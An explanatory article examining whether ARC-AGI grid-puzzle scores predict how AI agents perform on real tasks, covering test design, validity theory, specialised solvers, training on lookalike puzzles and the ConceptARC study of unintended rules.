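# Why grid-based reasoning puzzles may fail to predict how AI agents perform in the real world

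## What grid puzzles test, and the argument against relying on them

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a series of artificial intelligence tests made up of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver has to work out a hidden rule, and the coloured squares stand for nothing outside the puzzle. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he founded with Mike Knoop, now develops the tests under the name ARC-AGI (AGI stands for "artificial general intelligence") and runs competitions on them. Scores have risen quickly. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 99.9% on the newest version in September 2026 under the more favourable of two test set-ups.

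Critics think such a score is of little use to someone who wants an AI system to, say, process refunds for a shop or repair a company's software, because the puzzles leave out nearly everything those jobs involve. Defenders reply that leaving all this out is the only way to see whether a system can reason.

### A worked puzzle

Suppose a solver receives two example pairs and a new grid without its answer. In the drawing, B marks a blue cell, R marks a red cell, and a dot marks an empty cell.

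```
             input         output

Example 1    . . . . .     . . . . .
             B B . . .     B B . . .
             . . . B .     . . . R .
             . . . B B     . . . R R

Example 2    B B B B .     R R R R .
             . . . . .     . . . . .
             . B . . B     . B . . B
             . B . . .     . B . . .

New input    . B . . .
             B B B . B         ?
             . B . . B
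             . . . . B
```

After the first example, the rule could be that the lower object turns red, or the one on the right, the one with a bend, or the larger one. In the second example, a straight bar at the top turns red, and another object lies further to the right, so only size explains both examples. The new grid holds a cross of five cells and a bar of three. In the correct answer, the cross turns red and nothing else changes.

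Actual tasks are mostly bigger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and typically two to five example pairs (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*). A solver gets two attempts and has to get every cell right; there is no partial credit (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026, in their survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*). Every task has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another. Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, said in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that the test "teaches you a mini skill in the question" and then asks you to demonstrate it.

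To solve the invented task, a person must recognize that touching cells form one object, and must be able to count and compare. The designers call this kind of knowledge "core knowledge", a term from Elizabeth Spelke's work in developmental psychology. It covers objects that persist, goals, small numbers and simple geometry such as symmetry or inside and outside. People either have this knowledge at birth or pick it up very early with hardly any teaching.

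All three versions of the test rely only on core knowledge, but they differ in what solvers must do. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) has about 1,000 tasks, most of which involve a single transformation, such as objects falling to the bottom of the grid. It was vulnerable to brute force. In the first public competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the secret tasks, but all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by trying large numbers of candidate programs. Chollet and colleagues took this to mean that nearly half the tasks might reward computing power instead of the abstraction they wanted to test.

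ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but combines rules. Several rules may interact, each step may depend on the one before, or a colour in the grid may determine how a rule applies. Some tasks also use symbols. In one, rectangles with holes show what colour to give any shape with the same number of holes. The puzzle itself defines what the rectangles mean, so outside knowledge is irrelevant.

ARC-AGI-3 (2026) drops the example pairs and puts the solver into small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The solver gets no explanation of the goal or the controls and has to work them out by acting. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

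### Why the designers removed meaning

The puzzles' empty grids follow from Chollet's definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. Roughly, Chollet's formula divides the distance between a task and the solver's earlier experience (the "generalization difficulty") by the sum of the solver's prior knowledge and its experience with the task, then averages the result over a range of tasks. Two systems that solve the same task can therefore get quite different scores if one already knew part of the answer.

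ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* argues that skill alone is weak evidence of how well a system generalises, because developers can "buy" skill with enough training data. Ideally, testers would measure each system's prior knowledge and correct for it, but nobody knows how to do that for a model trained on a large part of the internet. ARC's designers instead try to hold prior knowledge constant by building tasks on which only core knowledge helps.

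The puzzles avoid language because, as ARC Prize points out, a question in English puts people who don't read English at a disadvantage, along with any AI system without heavy training on text. They also avoid specialised knowledge, because if a system has it and the human it competes with does not, the score measures "the developer's cleverness in encoding that knowledge". Vahdati and colleagues place ARC in the tradition of "culture-fair" tests for people, such as Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test from 1938. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games with no digits, no letters, no recognisable pictures of keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". The developers also keep each game's informal name secret, because a name might hint at the goal.

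Chollet and colleagues had 407 people attempt candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 and found no clear statistical relationship between performance and occupation, programming proficiency, mathematical background or self-rated aptitude for puzzles. They conclude that the tasks draw on general problem-solving and not on professional knowledge. This is decent evidence that the tasks test what their designers intended, although it relies on testers' self-reports. It also gives critics some support, because if good programmers do no better on these grids than other people, then whatever makes them good at programming seems to play little part in solving the grids.

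### What a score can predict

Researchers who study testing have terms for this disagreement, which the theory test for a driving licence can illustrate. The test is supposed to measure knowledge of the rules of the road. If it does, it has construct validity, the "construct" being the ability that a test's makers say it measures. An insurer cares instead about how many accidents the candidates go on to have. That outcome is the criterion, and the test has predictive validity to the degree that its scores forecast it. A theory test could measure knowledge of the rules perfectly and still be useless to the insurer if the drivers who crash know the rules as well as everybody else.

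The dispute over ARC is about whether its scores predict the competence of agents. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps and sees the results of its actions, such as one that books a flight by clicking through an airline's website and reading each page as it loads. Agent competence is how reliably such a system completes real tasks that people want done, under ordinary conditions. During a test, software called a harness connects the model to the task and supplies its memory, its tools and its view of what is happening, so a score reflects the model and the harness together.

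The main alternative to abstract puzzles is the domain-grounded simulator, an artificial test environment modelled on a real activity, such as a mock web shop with invented customers. Words like "refund" and "out of stock" keep their ordinary meaning in the simulator. A simulator resembles real-world tasks much more than a grid does, but separate evidence is needed to show that it predicts performance on them.

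### The argument and its three versions

Critics seldom write the case against ARC scores out in full. A fair reconstruction runs as follows.

1. An ARC task asks a solver to infer and apply rules about coloured cells, with core knowledge and nothing else to go on.
2. Real tasks also call for knowledge of what objects, words and actions stand for, and for abilities that no ARC task exercises, such as working out what a vague request means.
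3. ARC scores forecast success at real tasks only if the systems that score higher also tend to be better in these other respects.
4. It is not safe to assume that they are, because the training and engineering that raise an ARC score need not improve anything else.
5. So an ARC score, without separate evidence about real tasks, is a poor guide to agent competence.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. The puzzles' lack of resemblance to real-world tasks would not be enough by itself, since a cholesterol reading looks nothing like a heart attack but still helps predict one. Doctors trust the reading because researchers followed patients for years and recorded who had heart attacks. Similar evidence that ARC scores predict how AI agents perform in the real world would defeat the argument, even if the puzzles don't resemble real tasks.

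Critics who argue this way have at least three different faults in mind, and these do not all distort a score in the same direction.

One problem is construct under-representation, meaning that the puzzles omit part of what the job requires, as a driving theory test omits steering. In *Watson & Holmes*, a benchmark that uses detective stories from a tabletop game, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) credit ARC with needing no world knowledge and resisting leaks of test data, but write that its "narrow focus on abstract tasks" raises questions about whether performance carries over to broader reasoning. They raise this doubt while reviewing other benchmarks and offer no measurement there to support it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about artificial general intelligence, contains a similar warning that ARC may measure "aptitude at that puzzle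 class".

Better support for the charge of omission comes from the Foundation itself. Its paper on the third version of ARC says that today's reasoning models can automate work in a field when the underlying model knows enough about the field and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is correct. Human reasoning, the paper adds, is not bound to knowledge of a field in this way. If the paper is right about the models, an agent's success at work depends largely on knowledge of the field, which ARC's designers took out of the puzzles. An agent could therefore solve every grid and still not know enough about tax forms to fill one in.

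Grid puzzles leave out abilities that real work requires, so their scores mostly overstate how well an agent will do that work. A high score is no evidence that the agent has the missing abilities. A low score could also understate an agent's performance, because an agent that knows a trade thoroughly may seldom need to infer a rule from scratch.

Another fault is construct-irrelevant difficulty, which makes an agent look worse than it would be at work because the test's format causes failures unrelated to the ability being tested. In the same way, a candidate who knows the rules of the road can fail the theory test because the computer keeps freezing. People see an ARC grid as a picture, while a language model usually gets it as rows of numbers, and one wrong cell spoils an answer even when the solver has understood the rule. The harness can lower scores more than the grid does. OpenAI's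 *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, also dropped the record of the oldest moves. When the reasoning was kept and summaries replaced the deletions, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the model was the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the set-up. Customers who use that model in OpenAI's own products get the set-up with the memory.

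The last fault is that the space of ARC-like puzzles is narrow enough for developers to train on it directly. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a repeated cycle in which a developer has a model generate and solve new puzzles in the ARC style, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of puzzles, the secret test tasks closely resemble ones the model has practised, so it has little left to work out on the spot.

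The Foundation believes that this happened to its first two versions, by design or by accident. As evidence, it cites a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The passage is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data in training, which is unsurprising because ARC has hundreds of public tasks. It does not show how much of the model's score depended on that exposure. Competition entrants prepare for the test more openly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes a score of 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 to many separate choices of design, inference and training. The Foundation uses the term "domain-specific overfitting" for gains that come from building a system specifically for its games. Like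 omission, such preparation produces scores that overstate a system's ability.

These faults skew puzzle scores in different directions, so comparing the scores with performance at work can help tell them apart. If an agent fails at the puzzles but does well at work, that points to a problem with the format. If it excels at the puzzles but disappoints at work, the puzzles may omit abilities the work requires, or the agent may have been trained directly on such puzzles. A new kind of abstract puzzle can help check for this training, since an agent that learned to infer rules should still do well on it, unlike one that only practised on similar puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) applies a milder form of this check to ARC-AGI-1, testing whether a solver can reuse the rule it has just inferred in closely related applications. A better harness fixes a bad format, but addressing omission requires testing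 the missing abilities.

### The designers' reply

The ARC Prize Foundation argues that its games are relevant to real work. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it calls the test a lowest common denominator of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and says that "these are the same demands real-world tasks make of agents." It argues that agents will meet unfamiliar websites, internal tools, dashboards and forms that nobody described to them in advance, and will fail there in the same ways they fail in the games. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cleared the first level while misunderstanding what a click did, then carried the mistaken theory into the second level and never recovered.

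The reply is plausible, but it shows only that the games and the jobs share some demands. The games may still omit others. The claim that agents will fail in the same ways at work is a prediction, since ARC Prize's analysis covered 160 replays of its own games and no websites or forms.

One of its findings suggests a way the games differ from the jobs. The models kept mistaking the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves on the wrong theory. The designers took care to avoid any likeness to existing games, so relying on a familiar pattern is almost bound to be a mistake. On a checkout page that an agent has never seen before, the same habit usually works, because most checkout pages are alike in how they work.

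The Foundation also claims that its test has predictive value. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the first version was the only benchmark to identify precisely the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, and those models later made coding agents commercially useful. This is evidence in the test's favour, but it is a single episode recounted afterwards by the test's makers, who also attribute much of the success of coding agents to knowledge of the field and automatic checking.

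The designers make narrower claims elsewhere. Kamradt told Scientific American in 2025 that ARC-AGI-1 measures learning within "a scoped domain". After GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result, ARC Prize wrote that ARC-AGI-3 "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world", since its games have deterministic mechanics and fixed goals. A refund desk has neither, because the customer may change the request halfway through and the shop's policy may not cover the case.

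## General models and specialised puzzle solvers with similar ARC scores

On 20 December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation announced that o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released, had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, had scored 5%. The announcement, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), also reports that a large ensemble of low-compute entries from the Foundation's competition could score 81%. The two results come from different sets of hidden tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. But the scores are similar even though OpenAI built o3 for general use and the competition entries were built to solve coloured-grid puzzles.

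This bears on the fourth premise of the argument against ARC scores, that the training and engineering behind a higher score need not improve anything else. If a grid solver and a general model can get the same score, a buyer who sees only the score can't tell which one they are being offered.

### What o3's result signalled

Like OpenAI's earlier o1, o3 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out lengthy intermediate working before it answers. ARC Prize tested it on 100 "semi-private" tasks, which it does not publish but must send to outside companies' servers to test their models. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 at two settings, with 6 and 1,024 samples per task. It later put the cost at $26 and $4,560 per task, respectively, compared with the roughly $5 it had paid people. Chollet speculated that o3 searches through many possible lines of reasoning, guided by some kind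 of evaluator model.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released to customers in April 2025 was a different model from the December one, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. The released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and ARC Prize later listed it at 60.8% at high effort. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of ARC's public training tasks. According to a forum comment, *Worse performance was due to using a worse/less adapted agency scaffold*, the ARC Prize Foundation said OpenAI had told it that the released model had no reinforcement learning (training by reward) on ARC tasks and that the preview used more computing than any public model. Because both the training and the computing differed, the gap between the two models' scores doesn't measure how much the ARC training contributed.

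ARC Prize wrote in the December announcement that no other benchmark could have shown the breakthrough as explicitly. *ARC-AGI-3* also credits the first two versions of the test with signalling the rise of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Some of this proved correct. Before coding agents had found a large market, the announcement predicted that such capabilities would become "competitive with human work within a fairly short timeline". It also sensibly cautioned that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, was not AGI in Chollet's view, and would probably score under 30% on the coming ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored 3%. By December 2025 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on that second version. ARC Prize (2025) lists this rise alongside two other results from the same year, a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect score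 at the ICPC, a programming contest for university students. People who concluded from o3-preview's score that models would soon become much more useful were right.

They may not have needed ARC to reach that conclusion. AI Stats' *o1* and *o3*, two pages on a site that collects benchmark results, allow a rough check. Between o1 and the released o3, the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose 22 points, from 31% to 53%. The score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose 18 points, from 74% to 92%, and the score on Aider-Polyglot, a programming test, rose 19 points, from 62% to 81%. The comparison is loose because OpenAI reported the mathematics scores itself and the effort settings varied. Still, all three tests showed an improvement, and the programming test would have been the more natural one to watch for someone wondering about coding agents.

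ARC Prize's best answer is that models started with much lower scores on its test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, even though models had grown enormously in between. Since greater size had barely raised scores, a sudden jump suggests a new kind of system and not just a bigger one.

With outside help, though, ordinary language models could score higher than those numbers imply. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes a method that brought GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to about 50%. The method supplied each grid as an image and in several text forms, including one that marked which touching cells made up an object, and then instructed the model to reason about the puzzle. In early December 2024, two weeks before the o3 announcement, Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another ordinary language model, using an evolutionary search that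 ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* describes. In this kind of search, software has the model produce many candidate solutions, checks them against the examples and has the model revise the promising ones.

A score above 50% therefore showed that somebody had found an effective way to search for rules, but not whether the search happened inside a reasoning model or in software around a model. OpenAI had built the search into the model, where it could also help with mathematics and code, whereas a wrapper written for grids helps only with grids. The December 2024 result was informative because a general model had scored so well without such a wrapper.

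### Solvers built for grids

The winner of the 2020 competition solved about a fifth of the hidden tasks using a library of hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid or picking out its largest object. The program tried combinations of these until one turned every example input into its output, then applied that combination to the new grid. Like the other early entries, it did not use a language model. Similar searches dominated for three more years and reached about 30%.

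In 2024 the best competition score jumped to 53.5%, largely thanks to test-time training. A system that uses this technique further trains its neural network on each puzzle's own examples before answering.

Chollet and colleagues later tested several of these entries and several general models on the same semi-private tasks. ARChitects is the team behind a leading 2024 entry, and Icecuber is the program from 2020.

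| System | Built for | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | General use | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| ARChitects | ARC puzzles | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | General use | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| Icecuber | ARC puzzles | 17.0% | 1.6% |

On the first version of the test, ARChitects, the specialised 2024 entry, scored three points higher than o3, and a brute-force program from before ChatGPT scored only about four points lower than Claude 3.7. The second column adds little because Chollet and colleagues regard scores below 5% on ARC-AGI-2 as noise. A company choosing a programming assistant in May 2025 by the first column alone would have picked ARChitects over o3.

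Some specialised solvers are tiny. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes one that took an hour and a half to train on a single graphics card. Vakde turns each example into a string of symbols that holds an input grid and its output grid. Each symbol carries a position code with three coordinates, because the string represents two flat grids. Vakde then trains a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict each symbol from those before it. The network starts from scratch and trains only on ARC puzzles, with no ordinary text. These puzzles include the ones Vakde scores it on, with the answers to their test grids removed.

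One network now has to handle hundreds of different rules, so Vakde gives each puzzle its own list of adjustable numbers. The program adds this list to each symbol from the puzzle, and training tunes the lists along with everything else. In the invented puzzle where the largest object turns red, the two examples would push the list towards values that make the network put red cells in the right places. All the puzzles share the rest of the network, so training on one puzzle about objects can help with another. To produce an answer, the network receives the new input grid, combined with that puzzle's list, and generates the output symbol by symbol.

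The method solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. The first figure is close to the 41% that the released o3 scored at low effort, though o3 was tested on semi-private tasks. Vakde suggests that so little training is enough because every concept the evaluation puzzles require also occurs somewhere in the training puzzles.

This network can do nothing else because its only symbols are for grids, so it cannot take in text such as a customer's complaint. It also cannot attempt a new ARC puzzle until someone trains it again, because the new puzzle has no list of numbers before then.

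Other small solvers reach similar scores with different methods. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, won the Foundation's top paper award in 2025. It has 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The model keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes. In each round, it updates the notes several times using the puzzle and the current draft, then updates the draft from the notes. It can do this for up to 16 rounds, which gives it a chance to correct earlier mistakes. CompressARC, another prizewinner, has only 76,000 parameters. For each puzzle, it trains a new network for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, and it still solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set.

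A method for solving grid puzzles can be useful elsewhere, even if the solver itself has to be rebuilt. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, present AlexNot, a program with no neural network that uses evolutionary search to find short rules. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger had to build a separate version to recover equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business, and the grid score did not indicate how well that version would work.

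The winner of the 2025 competition falls between these programs and a general model. NVARC, built by two NVIDIA researchers, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task, the best result among 1,455 teams according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The researchers started with a language model of 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned it on synthetic puzzles, added test-time training and combined the result with components based on the Tiny Recursive Model. NVIDIA wrote that the system had beaten far larger and more expensive models, and called it a breakthrough in "AGI-style reasoning". The score supports the first claim for grid puzzles, but the second would need evidence from another kind of task.

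General models can also get help from specialised software. Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' models, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% in late 2025. Its software has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks the output and has the model fix the errors. The Decoder reports that when an observer objected that this might not transfer to real applications, Poetiq replied that the ARC solver was specialised but the larger system that produced it was meant for general use. That may well be true, but the 23-point gain came from the specialised solver.

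### The 2026 competition and a general coding agent

NVARC's winning score was beaten a year later. On 4 December 2026 the Foundation released the results of ARC Prize 2026, in which Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Chen won the first Grand Prize in the competition's history, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85%, the Foundation's target, and that 8,466 teams took part across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, entries had to stay within the efficiency limits of Kaggle, which hosts the contest, and 2026 was the last year for this version of the test.

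Small networks also improved. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. NVARC's model, about fifty times as large, had won the year before with 24%, although that score was on the private tasks.

Frieder's entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, falls between a general model and a specialised puzzle solver. It is built around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-source language model with 176 billion parameters, which runs inside Codex, software made for coding agents. For each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, several agents work independently in separate workspaces, writing and testing programs that might transform the input grid into the output. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. A programmer who suspects a bug works in much the same way, writing a fix, running it and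 checking the result.

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the same kind of agent tests its ideas about the rules with short batches of moves. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and scripts worth reusing to files, which it can consult after older material has dropped out of the model's working memory. Frieder did not train the model on the test games or give it a learned strategy for exploring them. This entry scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard.

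The main parts of this near-winning system are also used commercially elsewhere. That counts against the idea that only puzzle specialists can win a puzzle contest, and it gives some support to the Foundation's belief that grids and coding draw on common abilities. But the contest also shaped the system. To fit the model onto four modest graphics processors, Frieder removed some of its internal components, stored others at very low numerical precision, and retrained it to limit the damage. One selected submission in each contest also used weights from reinforcement learning. A grid score doesn't show how much the pruning hurt the model's performance in other work, or whether the extra training helped with anything else. Running the finished entry and the original model on ordinary software repairs would answer both questions.

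### How practice on lookalike puzzles replaces adaptation

The largest-object puzzle shows how training on generated puzzles helps a solver. The Foundation suspects that this practice is behind some scores on the first two versions of ARC. A solver that has never seen such puzzles has to see the touching cells as objects, think of comparing their sizes, and check the idea against both examples. A solver trained on millions of machine-made puzzles has probably practised recolouring the largest object, recolouring the smallest, deleting the tallest, and hundreds of similar rules, so it only has to find which one fits the examples. Both solvers turn the cross red and get full marks, but only the one that worked out the rule has shown an ability that might help with a form or tool unlike anything in its training.

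According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this shortcut works only if the hidden tasks are very similar in kind to the public ones and the practice puzzles densely cover the space of possible tasks. Dense coverage was easy to achieve for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 because a program can check the answers to practice puzzles. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) points out that some competition teams had already trained on large numbers of artificial ARC tasks in 2024, and that the contest's limits on computing do not apply to such training.

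The evidence for commercial models is indirect. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour names without being prompted to, which shows that it had been exposed to ARC material. However, ARC Prize says it does not know how much this exposure helps models solve the puzzles.

A drop in score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 does not by itself show that a system had relied on practice with the older puzzles, because the newer ones are also harder. Vahdati and colleagues compared seven systems on both versions and found that all of them did worse on the second, losing between 23% and 77% of their original score. People also do worse. Their average individual accuracy falls from 76% to 60%, a loss of about 21%, and their typical solving time rises from 30 seconds to 300. The system with the smallest drop therefore lost about as large a share of its score as people did. MindsAI, a specialised competition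 entry, lost the most of the seven, which would fit the idea that its skill was narrow. But the released o3, a general model, fell even further, from 53% to 3%.

### Does ARC reward trial and error?

Pfister and Jud, who work at Lab42, the Swiss institute that ran the ARC contests of 2022 and 2023, raise a more basic objection. It would apply even if no developer had ever generated a practice puzzle. They argue that core knowledge about grids consists of a small, finite set of operations, and that every rule is some combination of them. Each example also has exactly one correct output, so a solver can test any combination before submitting an answer. A machine with enough computing power can therefore keep trying combinations until one passes.

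Pfister and Jud argue that few problems outside the test have this structure. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on an unfamiliar coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver may not get another attempt after a serious mistake. A robot can rehearse its grip on a cup in a simulation, but only if its designers already understand cups and grips well enough to simulate them. Pfister and Jud add that the hardest part of a real problem is often deciding how to frame it, including which facts matter and how they are connected. In ARC, the framing is given. The solver must find the simplest rule that turns the left-hand grid into the right-hand one. They conclude that o3's score came from knowledge and computing power rather than intelligence.

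The competition's rules address part of this objection. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists a private set of tasks, no internet access and enforced limits on computing. Keeping the tasks private stops developers from storing the answers, although Pfister and Jud note that teams could run their programs on the private set several hundred times and tune them to it. Secrecy does little to prevent trial and error, because each task comes with examples on which a solver can test possible rules.

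The limits on computing matter more, and Pfister and Jud concede that these limits would have kept the same method from reaching a score like o3's. With a library of 100 operations, there are 10,000 possible sequences of two steps, a million of three and 10 billion of five. Vahdati and colleagues find that rules deeper than two or three steps overwhelm current search methods. A solver with a fixed amount of computing therefore has to guess which few rules are worth trying, and knowing this is a large part of what people mean by insight. Frieder's agents had twelve hours for the whole test, an average of three minutes for each of the 240 hidden tasks that Case and Danger report.

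The results for o3-preview also fit badly with the claim that it succeeded by trying huge numbers of combinations. It scored 75.7% with six samples per task, and increasing that to 1,024 added less than 12 points. Each sample averaged more than 50,000 tokens (fragments of words), and some of that working may have been search. But that claim rests on Chollet's speculation about o3's design, which Pfister and Jud treat as established. A few months later, the released o3 scored 60.8% at about 50 cents a task.

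None of this changes their point about checking. However a solver chooses its guesses, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 let it test them against the examples without risk and find out when one is wrong, although a rule that fits every example may still not be the one the designers intended. ARC-AGI-3 limits this somewhat by counting every move in a game against the player, but it doesn't count internal reasoning or tool use. Pfister and Jud go much further, proposing to test each system once in a series of unfamiliar simulated worlds, one of which could be a gas planet in four dimensions. Such a test would resemble work at a refund desk even less than ARC does, because they want to measure intelligence in general and consider a focus on human tasks a distraction.

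Being able to check an attempt before submitting it may help explain why ARC scores and the performance of coding agents rose together. Software is one of the few kinds of paid work that allows similar checks, since an agent can run its code against a set of tests, read the error messages and try again before anyone else sees the result. If so, progress on ARC is a better predictor of performance in programming than in jobs where the first attempt counts, such as sending a payment or replying to an angry customer.

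## Correct grids from unintended rules: the ConceptARC study

ARC scores only the finished grid, so a solver can earn full marks with a rule the designers didn't intend, or get the grid wrong despite finding the intended rule. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied how often each happens by having three AI models state the rule behind every answer and comparing those rules with people's.

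The study relies on a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is observable behaviour such as a test score, and competence, which is the general ability behind it. A pupil who has memorised the answers performs better than their competence warrants, and one who knows the material but misreads the answer sheet performs worse. When performance doesn't reflect competence, the test loses construct validity, and its score becomes a less reliable basis for predicting anything else.

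### The experiment

The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler benchmark in the style of ARC-AGI-1 that Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023. It has ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" or "count", and the tasks were meant to be easy for people. Each task has three test grids, for a total of 480.

Beger and colleagues treated each test grid as a separate task and gave all 480 to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models saw the grids in two versions, one as text, with a digit for each colour, and the other as pictures. They did both versions with and without the ability to write and run Python code. They had one attempt per task and had to return a rule in plain English along with the grid. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished answers from the 2023 study, whose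 online participants had seen the tasks as pictures and drawn their answers in an editing tool.

The table gives the share of correct grids, with o3 at medium effort.

| Solver | Text | Text with Python | Images | Images with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

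On text, o3 did slightly better than people. On images, it failed almost completely without Python, which probably helped by letting it run image-processing code on the picture. Some of the models' errors on text also had little to do with reasoning. When the researchers accepted grids with stray brackets, commas or slashes, Claude's score without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, about the same as people's.

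### Three classes of rule

Members of the team then read the stated rules and sorted them into three classes. A correct and intended rule fits the examples and uses the idea the task's designers had in mind. A correct but unintended rule fits the examples but uses some other pattern. An incorrect rule fails to fit some or all of the examples. When four team members independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average, so the classes are reasonably clear but leave room for judgement.

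In one task, the grid holds several coloured shapes, and the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom ones. Claude stated this rule. o3 proposed removing the smallest shapes, which did not fit all the examples. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule happens to fit every example, but the text format assigns the colour numbers arbitrarily, such as 2 for red and 4 for yellow, so nobody looking at the picture could tell which colour comes first.

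A smaller, invented version shows how such a rule fails. Here 0 is an empty cell, 1 is blue, 2 is red and 4 is yellow.

```
             input       output

Example      1 1 0 0     0 0 0 0
             0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0
             0 4 4 0     0 4 4 0
             0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0
             0 0 2 2     0 0 0 0

New input    4 4 0 0
             0 0 0 0
             0 1 1 0        ?
             0 0 0 0
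             0 0 2 2
```

All the bars have two cells, so Gemini's rule falls back on the colour numbers. In the example, it removes colours 1 and 2, which are the top and bottom bars, and gets the right answer. In the new input, it removes colours 1 and 2 again and leaves the yellow bar at the top, but the correct answer keeps the middle bar, which is blue (colour 1). When three equal bars have randomly chosen colours, the middle one has the highest number a third of the time, so the rule would still sometimes produce the correct grid.

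Gemini's grid for the real task was wrong, so its score reflected the problem. In another task, the right answer was the colour in the middle of the input, but Claude's rule was to take the least frequent values, sort them and return the second smallest. For a row that reads 2 5 8, both rules give 5. For 5 2 8, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. The two rules happened to agree on the actual test grid, so Claude got full marks despite using an unintended rule.

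The next table shows the kinds of rules behind the correct grids. The models worked on text with Python, and the people worked on images.

| Solver | Correct and intended | Correct but unintended | Incorrect | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

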